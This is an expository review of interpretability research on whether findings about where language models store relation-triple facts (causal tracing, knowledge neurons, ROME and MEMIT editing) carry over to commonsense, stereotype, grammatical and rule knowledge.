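# Do findings from relation-triple completion hold for other kinds of knowledge in language models?

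## Triples, transformers and claims about where knowledge is stored

A language model is a program trained to predict words from the text around them. This training also enables it to complete statements of fact. After the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models continue with "Seattle". A model is a stack of layers, and the MLP layer is the part of each one that processes every word position separately. The best-known proposal for how models produce such answers is that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. On their account, a middle MLP layer receives an encoding of the subject (such as the Space Needle) and adds properties of that subject learned in training. Attention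 in later layers then copies the summed information to the end of the prompt. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which constructs fact-storing MLP layers directly, still counts this line of experiments as strong evidence that MLP layers are a place where models store facts.

Each statement in the 2022 experiment expressed a relation triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). In triple completion, the prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object as its next word.

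Much of what a model learns from text does not take the form of relation triples. For example, it learns that people eat bread, that English has "these students" and not "these student", how to compute a geometric mean, and the stereotype that nurses are women. Whether the middle MLP layers also store this knowledge matters for model editing, which changes a few weights to alter one answer. Many editing methods start from an assumption about where the knowledge is stored, and an edit to the wrong layers could leave a stereotype or a faulty rule in place.

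### From a prompt to the next word

GPT models, like most language models since 2018, are transformers. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe the common design. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become three). It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through the stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100 of them. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Layers update hidden states by addition. Meng and colleagues write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*. Each layer changes this state by the sum of two contributions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP layer:

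$$h_i^{(l)} - h_i^{(l-1)} = \text{attention}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head adds a weighted mixture of the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens to the current position. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a function that lets some values through and suppresses others, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret this as a key-value memory, in which the first matrix checks for patterns and the second adds whatever is associated with the patterns that are present. The patterns can be quite shallow. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, cite units that respond to periods of time ending in the letter "a", and they doubt that such contents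 deserve to be called knowledge.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Experiments on triples usually measure one of these probabilities, such as that of "Seattle".

In a GPT model, word order limits where an answer can form, because each token has access only to the tokens before it. At "Needle", the model has the subject but not yet the relation. It produces the answer at "of", several words later, so attention has to carry anything an MLP layer contributes at "Needle" to that position. Masked models such as BERT are instead trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides.

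### Why triples became the standard material

Databases such as Wikidata stored facts as triples before anyone used triples to test language models. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced this use in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, with a benchmark called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). They took facts from four sources and turned each into a sentence with a gap. For "place of birth", they wrote the template "S was born in O", filled in the subject and hid the object. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens, and on the main measure it scored a point if the recorded object came first. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the hidden object.

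Two of their design choices narrowed what the test could cover. They kept only objects one token long, because longer answers involve extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. They also never hid the relation, because people can word a relation in many ways, with no single correct wording. The results for BERT-large, the strongest model overall in the comparison, were as follows.

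| Source | Content | Items | BERT-large correct | Guessing by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| T-REx | 41 Wikidata relations | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |
| ConceptNet | 16 commonsense relations | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| SQuAD | Reworded quiz-style questions | 305 | 17.4% | not reported |

The last column shows a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. BERT-large had 340 million parameters, and its scores don't indicate how much the models of 2026 know, but the differences between sources are still informative. The benchmark included commonsense knowledge from the start, and BERT-large beat the baseline by 14 points on ConceptNet, the commonsense source, and by 10 on T-REx, so commonsense was not clearly the weaker area. Within T-REx, accuracy was 74.5% for relations that pair each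 subject with exactly one object, such as "capital of", and 24.3% for relations in which many subjects go with many objects. The score therefore depends in good part on how many acceptable answers a relation has.

Individual commonsense items show the same difficulty. For "Ravens can", BERT-large ranked the recorded answer, "fly", first. For "Birds have", it ranked "wings" first, but the recorded answer was "feathers". For "A pond is for", it ranked "swimming" first, but the recorded answer was "fish". The scoring sets aside alternative answers that the database lists as valid, but not valid answers that the database omits.

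Later work mostly left these items out. According to *KAMEL*, a later dataset for the same purpose, most follow-up studies focused on the T-REx part. *Entities as Experts* (2020) gave an early sign that this choice would matter. The model it tested, which had a dedicated memory for named entities, did much better than BERT on T-REx and SQuAD but far worse on ConceptNet, where most answers are ordinary words such as "fly", "cry" and "happy".

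Researchers prefer triples largely because they are convenient. Thousands are already available, each has one short answer, and a program can score them. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers can trace a fact to particular training sentences, whereas syntax generalises over a large and diverse set of sentences. Triples also suit experiments inside the model such as causal tracing, which needs a marked subject and a single answer. Causal tracing corrupts the subject, restores one hidden state, and measures how far the right answer recovers.

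Researchers still use triples to study factual knowledge. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) builds its test from 500 triples, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) assumes for its theory that triples can represent all factual knowledge. Even if that assumption is right, it covers only one kind of knowledge. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) borrow a scheme from education research that divides knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowing which strategy works when). They place triples only in the factual category.

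### What other content lacks

A triple has a named subject, a truth value, and one right answer that can be placed at the end of the sentence. Other kinds of content lack some or most of these properties.

| Content | Example | Named subject | One right answer | True or false | Answer comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic fact | The Space Needle is in Seattle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
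| Commonsense | People eat bread | No, a general category | No, also rice or meat | More or less plausible | Yes, in a completion |
| Stereotype | The nurse said that she was tired | No, a social group | No | No, only a leaning towards "she" or "he" | No |
| Agreement | Carl cures those horses | No | No, also "these" | Grammatical or not | No |
| Rule | The geometric mean of *a* and *b* is √(*ab*) | A concept | Yes, but in several forms | Yes | Yes, often several tokens |

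The first difficulty with commonsense knowledge is that a prompt can have several correct answers. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, point out that rice, meat and bread all complete "People eat", so checking only the model's top word is a poor test of what it has learned. Stereotypes have no correct word to check for. An experimenter can compare the probabilities of "she" and "he" after "The nurse said that", but this measures how strongly the model prefers one pronoun, and neither pronoun is an error.

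Grammatical agreement fits the triple format least well. Niu and colleagues recast it in a similar three-part form, with a source ("horses"), a target ("those") and a grammatical phenomenon in place of the relation. But here the source comes after the target. BERT can still use it because it reads both sides of the gap, while a GPT model has to produce "those" before "horses" has appeared. An advantage of grammar over facts is that the wrong alternative is well defined ("that horses"), whereas the possible wrong answers for Canada's capital are practically endless.

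Rules pose the opposite problem from commonsense, because the same rule can be expressed in many ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance. An instance for the geometric mean would be that the mean of 16 and 9 is 12. A single completion can't establish that a model has the rule, because the model should get all three forms right and give the correct mean for every other pair of numbers.

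### Knowledge type and task format

The type of knowledge a test covers can vary independently of its task format, so a triple does not have to be tested by completion. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) puts the same triples into six formats: completion, fill-in-the-blank, open question, multiple choice, multiple choice where the task is to pick the wrong answer, and judging a statement true or false. For example, all six formats can test the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

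Prompt format alone can greatly change how often a model produces facts it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model that learned capitals from plain statements reproduced 98.3% of them when the prompt had the form of the training statement, but only 0.2% when the prompt was a request in list form. A second model, whose earlier training had presented other facts in five forms, received the same training on the capitals and answered 97.0% of the list requests.

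Studies that move beyond triples often change both the type of knowledge and the test format. Gupta and colleagues had good reason to drop completion when testing commonsense, and instead had the model label statements true or false. They also had to fine-tune their GPT-2 models first, because the models did poorly on the task without it. If such a study finds the important hidden states somewhere new, the cause could be the commonsense knowledge, the true/false format or the fine-tuning. Comparing the results with those for encyclopedic facts, using the same format and a model fine-tuned in the same way, would help separate these causes.

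### Three senses of transfer

If an experiment on commonsense knowledge also points to MLP layers, whether the finding from triples has transferred depends on which parts of that finding must stay the same.

In the strictest sense, the two kinds of knowledge share components, meaning that the model uses the same heads, neurons or weights for both. A circuit is a subset of components that reproduces a behaviour when the rest are switched off. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something with the circuit for naming the colour of an object. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuits were common to both.

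This overlap is easy to overinterpret, especially for MLP layers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that every circuit it examined, for grammar and for other tasks, included every MLP layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of which were entire MLP layers. Overlap is almost guaranteed when whole MLP layers are counted as single components. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. Attention heads shared by two tasks may also do different things in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that such heads often produce different outputs for different tasks, and *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that both the facts a head responds to and its effect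 on later components can change.

A weaker sense is a shared pattern, in which different parts play the same roles at similar depths. Commonsense knowledge might use different neurons from knowledge of capitals, but still in middle MLP layers and at the last word of the subject. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws similar distinctions for comparing models, whose components can match separately in function, position and relations to other components. He tracked heads that attend to the previous token in small Pythia models trained from different random starting points. The heads emerged at very similar moments in training, but their positions in the network varied considerably more, so a match in one respect does not guarantee a match in another.

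A shared method is the weakest form of transfer, where the same procedure gives a usable answer for new content but nothing else carries over. Niu and colleagues used a search designed for knowledge neurons, single MLP units said to express a fact, to trace singular and plural determiners to one neuron each. That search adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain, so a small result is partly built into it.

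Middle MLP layers can be said to store knowledge in general only if different kinds of knowledge show at least the same pattern, and the claim that a model has a single store for everything it knows requires those kinds of knowledge to use the same components.

### Construct validity and external validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence about construct validity. It also found that 81.3% used exact matching against a recorded answer, the scoring method that makes triples convenient.

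Elazar and colleagues asked whether a model completes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in" by ignoring the word "born" and naming the place that occurs most often with Obama in the training text, which in their illustration is Chicago. They estimated the influence of such counts in 32 models and found that the counts do affect the answers. For many other people, the most frequent place will also be the birthplace, so a model that uses this shortcut will answer correctly. An experiment that locates the source of those answers has located an association between two names rather than knowledge of where someone was born. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) describes studies in which BERT's accuracy on LAMA prompts fell steeply once the prompt contained a negation or an irrelevant sentence, which raises the suspicion that BERT also relies on such associations.

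External validity is whether a result holds beyond the conditions of the study (*Measurement as Bricolage*, 2025). A test can be sound in other respects and still lack external validity. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the search for factual associations across several model families. In GPT-type models, early MLP layers played a key role, which is broadly in line with the 2022 claim, though the depth differed. In models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, the associations were concentrated more in attention. Where the associations are found therefore varies between models even when the content tested is still triples.

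*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating explicitly which populations, tasks and systems a result should extend to. Trott argues that interpretability researchers have trouble doing this for models because nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. The same problem applies to the kinds of knowledge tested. A thousand Wikidata triples can represent Wikidata triples, but extending the result to stereotypes or grammar requires evidence from those areas.

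## How experiments on triples locate a fact

Localisation means attributing a model's behaviour to particular layers, heads, neurons or weights. The claim that middle MLP layers store facts rests mainly on causal tracing. A search for individual neurons and experiments that block attention between words support parts of the claim and complicate others. Researchers developed these procedures on triples, and several steps depend on that format.

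### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves every hidden state.

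In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") before the first layer. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the expected answer is still a city, but the model can no longer identify the landmark and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

In the restored run, the model starts from the noised subject again, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the state saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds normally, so later layers at that position and attention heads at later positions can use the clean state. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried enough information about the Space Needle to restore the answer.

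The indirect effect measures this recovery. For the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, Meng and colleagues define it as

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where *o* is the correct object and the asterisk marks a run with a noised subject. The total effect, the clean probability minus the corrupted one, is 0.922 in the Space Needle example. If restoring a middle-layer state at "le" raised "Seattle" to, say, 0.6, the indirect effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the total. The prompt has nine tokens, so a map of every single state in GPT-J takes 252 restored runs.

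A large indirect effect shows that a state is sufficient to restore the answer, but not that it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that testing for necessity requires the opposite experiment, which puts a corrupted state into a clean run.

Corrupting only the subject works for triples because the subject singles out the answer. If an experimenter added noise to "People" in "People eat", the word "eat" would remain, and the model might still favour names of foods. Little probability would be lost, so restoring hidden states could recover little. Meng and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary facts when they used much weaker noise. The total effect became very small, and they could hardly tell the hidden states apart. For grammatical agreement, the experimenter would first have to decide which word to treat like the subject of a triple.

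The formula also tracks the probability of only one object. Suppose restoring a state raises the probability of "rice" after "People eat" from 0.05 to 0.25 and leaves that of "bread" unchanged. If the dataset records "bread" as the answer, the indirect effect is zero, even though the state affects which food the model predicts. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable foods would help, but only with a fairly complete list of them. For a stereotype, the experimenter would have to measure the change in the gap between the probabilities of "she" and "he".

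### The average result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues selected 1,000 prompts from CounterFact, their dataset of facts, keeping only those for which GPT-2 XL's continuation included the correct object before any other capitalised word. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted runs, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest average effects at two positions.

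| What they restored | Position | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 |

The new finding was an effect at the last token of the subject, several words before the end of the prompt. MLP layers accounted for much more of this effect than attention did. There was also an effect at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model produces its answer there.

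Meng and colleagues tested this role for MLP layers further by restoring a hidden state as before while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no comparable difference. The states in the lowest layers therefore seem to work through the MLP layers above them.

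Based on these results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers recall a fact at the last token of the subject. It also conjectures that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, although attention in the first layers mattered more in these two models than in GPT-2 XL.

Filtering for facts the model knows is reasonable, because if the model doesn't produce the answer, there is no probability for the experiment to reduce. But this filter would distort a sample of commonsense knowledge, because it would mostly keep items with one dominant answer, which are the items most like triples. The rule about capitalised words couldn't work for answers such as "bread" or "fly". The filter for known facts couldn't be applied to stereotypes, because they have no correct answer to check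 against.

The map is also coarse, and can identify a region of the network but not a single layer. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at a time, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that restoring several layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects.

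### Variation behind the average

To average results over prompts of different lengths, Meng and colleagues grouped token positions by role, such as the last token of the subject. A prompt without a named subject has no such position, so including its results in the average would require a new way to align tokens across prompts.

Even among triples, some facts don't fit the average pattern, and Meng and colleagues show examples. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. When the model had to name the instrument a person plays, no MLP layers were decisive at the tokens of the person's name, and the model seemed to predict the piano from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. Niu and colleagues report that many individual facts lack the average pattern. Hase and colleagues located 652 facts in GPT-J, and many had their strongest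 effects outside the range that editing methods target, layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Rewording a prompt can also change which layer tracing identifies, even when the fact stays the same. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), tracing in GPT-2 XL identified layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower led to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are a few demonstrations rather than a systematic test, and the layers tended to fall in the same broad region. Still, these results give little reason to attribute a fact to one particular layer.

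Part of the pattern comes from the noise. Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another of the same kind and length, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, and compared the results with those from noise on 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 in GPT-2 XL, while replacement produced a much less visible one. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings by giving it inputs unlike any in its training data. They don't conclude that the peak is an illusion, and replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks.

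Replacement may suit other kinds of knowledge better than noise does. Agreement items have natural partners ("horse" for "horses"), and so do general categories ("Cows eat" for "People eat"). The experimenter can then compare the scores of two answers, such as "those" and "that", without calling either a fact. But the partner needs a different preferred answer, which could be hard to arrange when both prompts allow many answers.

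The results also depend on the choice of measure. Zhang and Nanda prefer to compare logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If the logit of "Seattle" rises by 2 and all others stay the same, a probability of 0.27 becomes 0.73, but a probability of 0.001 becomes only 0.007. Two states can therefore add the same amount to a logit and have very different indirect effects on probability. This would be a particular problem for commonsense prompts, where the probability is spread over many answers, so each starts low.

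The type of intervention can affect whether MLP layers or attention appear more important. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* used 100 known facts per model. In its Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but holding the same outputs at their corrupted values barely reduced the recovery. The paper attributes this small reduction to the second procedure not suppressing attention enough. Setting the outputs to zero instead again indicated that early attention was important.

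### Knowledge neurons

The search for knowledge neurons looks at much smaller components, single MLP units. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) developed the search on BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 such units each. It used fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___."

Their method, integrated gradients, raises one unit from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds along the way. For unit *i* in layer *l*, with normal value $\overline{w}$, the attribution score is

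$$\text{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

where $P_x$ is the probability of the correct answer to prompt *x*. If only this unit changes, the integral equals the difference between the probability with the unit at its normal value and the probability with the unit at zero. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

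Two thresholds then reduce the number of neurons. The first keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for each prompt. The second keeps the neurons shared by most prompts that express the same fact in different words, to remove those that respond to a particular word or sentence structure. The required share of prompts starts at 70% and changes in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The final average was 4.13, which mostly reflects this stopping rule.

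The suppression test is better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31.17%. Suppressing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by just 1.47%. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. So the search finds neurons with a fairly specific influence on the answer. But about 71% of the original probability remained when those neurons were suppressed, so most of the support for the answer came from elsewhere.

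Most of the neurons were in the top layers of BERT, whereas Meng and colleagues, using causal tracing, found their effect in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the gap, where BERT produces the answer, and Meng and colleagues found the MLP effect at the end of the subject.

With several right answers, the search would have to run once for each, and it could find different neurons for "bread" and "rice". Comparing wordings assumes that they all express the same fact and call for the same answer. This is easy to arrange for a capital city but harder for a stereotype, where rewording can change how strongly a sentence suggests a pronoun. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) keeps the basic design in its baseline for finding neurons, a later variant of integrated gradients that scores one correct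 answer and applies a threshold.

### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing identifies states that can restore an answer, but it does not show how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each model. They describe three steps.

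Early MLP layers first enrich the subject by adding many things associated with it to the hidden state at its last token, whichever relation the prompt asks about. Geva and colleagues turned this hidden state into a ranking of tokens, as the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "suit" and "Tony". They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share approached 50% in the later layers. Switching off early MLP layers, ten at a time, reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

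Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues showed this with attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another over a range of layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from attending to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the effect at higher layers. Information about the relation therefore arrives before information about the subject.

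Finally, attention extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's contribution to the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Attention does more than copy the top word from the subject's hidden state, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average.

Like the 2022 proposal, this account focuses on the subject's last token, but it differs on where the model stores the fact. The enrichment happens in early as well as middle MLP layers. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one attention head also linked the subject to the answer, so attention may store part of the association too.

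Measuring enrichment with Wikipedia requires a subject that has paragraphs about it. The procedure also discards common words, which would almost certainly include "those", "she" and "he", words that matter for agreement and many stereotypes. A model could add information about grammatical number to "horses" without the measure detecting it.

Geva and colleagues also treat the first token of an answer as the whole answer, so "Wash" counts as "Washington". This is often good enough for place names. When the answer is a rule, many right and wrong formulas begin with the same symbol, so the first token may give no evidence of whether the model has the rule. For commonsense prompts, different acceptable answers could begin with the same token, or the same answer could begin with different tokens.

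### Several mechanisms and several paths

Later experiments on triples found more than one source for an answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8b and separated the contributions of individual attention heads. Some heads read mainly from the subject and promote facts about it even when they are irrelevant to the prompt. For example, such a head promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the relation and promote many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers promote many answers that fit the relation. Each contribution may be too weak or too unspecific to determine the answer alone, but together they favor the word that fits both subject and relation.

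When researchers score answers by comparing "Italy" with "Spain", they cancel out the effect of any component that promotes all countries equally, so the experiment misses the part of the model that determines that the answer should be a country. For "People eat", the equivalent part would promote foods in general, which may be most of the relevant knowledge, since any common food is an acceptable answer.

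Newer models show even more redundancy. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts with one-token answers that the model got right. The earliest layer after which the subject needed no further processing was, on average, layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

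They then searched for a minimal set of layers that still led to the answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the subject through only the chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The minimal sets averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input vectors as a layer. In 33.1% of cases for Llama and 78.6% for Qwen, the set skipped at least one layer along the way.

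When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different set of layers that worked for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. They acknowledge that a model may never use these alternatives in an undisturbed run. The findings still weaken the idea that each fact has one location. If several sets of layers can produce the same answer, a successful restoration at one set does not rule out the others.

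Of the early findings, mainly the sequence of steps has survived. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe recall as a process in which information gathers at the subject's last token, the relation arrives through attention, and the model retrieves the object. They add that several mechanisms at different positions contribute to retrieval. For other types of knowledge, it is more realistic to look for this sequence than for a match in one particular layer.

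### Adapting the methods to other prompts

Causal tracing does not require all of these restrictions. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) applied it to relations with many objects: the cities of a country, the songs of an artist and the films of an actor. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three answers and traced each answer separately. They scored the answer that the model was about to give, rather than one correct object fixed in advance. They added noise to the subject in some experiments and to the earlier answers in others, because the model needs the earlier answers to avoid repeating itself.

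Both kinds of noise had an effect, and the best restorations recovered about 0.55 in probability. When the noise was on the subject, the MLP effects were largest in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last position. A separate analysis of what each component promotes showed that MLP layers at the last position promote all three answers, including those the model has already given. Attention and MLP layers then suppress the repeats. The early effect at the subject agrees with the results for single-answer triples, but a test with one answer would not reveal the late MLP layers' role in promoting several answers and suppressing repeats.

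To filter for correct answers, Yan and Jia kept only cases where all three answers were in their dataset, which left 72.6% of countries but only 12.6% of artists for the Llama model. They point out that exact matching rejected some valid answers, such as a film title without its subtitle. It would probably reject more valid answers on commonsense lists. Every item in the study still had a named subject.

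Popovič and Färber relaxed a different restriction, that everything relevant must come before the answer. They gave each of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a whole sentence with the names blanked out, then prompted it to write the sentence again with the blanks filled. When the model reaches the object, the words on both sides of the gap are already in its context. A simple classifier using the contributions of attention heads just before the object could pick the right relation out of five with about 90% accuracy. The same layout could help with agreement, because "horses" would be in a GPT-type model's context before it had to produce "that" or "those".

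## Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Meng and colleagues reasoned that if causal tracing points to an MLP layer, and changing that layer's weights changes the model's answer, then the layer stored the fact. After tracing facts to middle MLP layers, they edited GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits to middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18. This roughly agreed with the tracing effect, which had peaked at layer 15.

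That agreement is between averages over many facts. If the reasoning is sound, it should also hold for individual facts, so a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 17 should be easier to edit there than one with a weak effect.

### How ROME rewrites a layer

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second matrix, *W*, of one MLP layer. It treats *W* as a memory that converts a key vector representing the subject into a value vector containing facts about that subject. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps.

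First, ROME computes the key. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that reach *W* at the subject's last token. Next, it searches for a value, an output of this layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty limits changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark keeps its other properties. Finally, it inserts the pair into the matrix:

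$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $k_*$ is the key, $v_*$ is the new value, and *C* summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, and *C* helps limit how much the edit disturbs other subjects.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes ROME's successor, MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once. MEMIT computes the change needed in the hidden state at the last of several adjacent layers, then divides that change among those layers.

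Neither method looks for the weights that produce "Seattle". The search for a value only needs an output strong enough to produce "Paris", so it might succeed at a layer that contributed little to the original answer.

### Scoring an edit

Three scores are common. Hase and colleagues define the rewrite score as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

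where *p* is the probability of the new answer. In one of their examples, the edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden. If the probability of "Sweden" rose from 0.02 to 0.51, the score would be 0.5. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects that share the original answer, such as another university in Spain, where the edit should change nothing. It divides the change in the probability of "Sweden" by the largest change possible and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1.

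Meng and colleagues had used simpler versions that count how often one answer is more probable than the other. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also changed the answer to every edited prompt, but the figure for neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%. Because ROME's edits were effective and fairly specific, it was plausible that they had been made where the model stores the fact.

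### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on the 652 CounterFact facts they had traced in GPT-J. They used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, the default, and at eight other layers between 1 and 28. They then compared each edit's rewrite score with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured as the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring five adjacent MLP layers.

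At layer 6, the correlation was -0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most layers, it was close to zero. In a regression predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

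The average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others. The 94.7% therefore doesn't mean that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer. Because nearly all edits succeeded, there was also little variation for tracing to predict.

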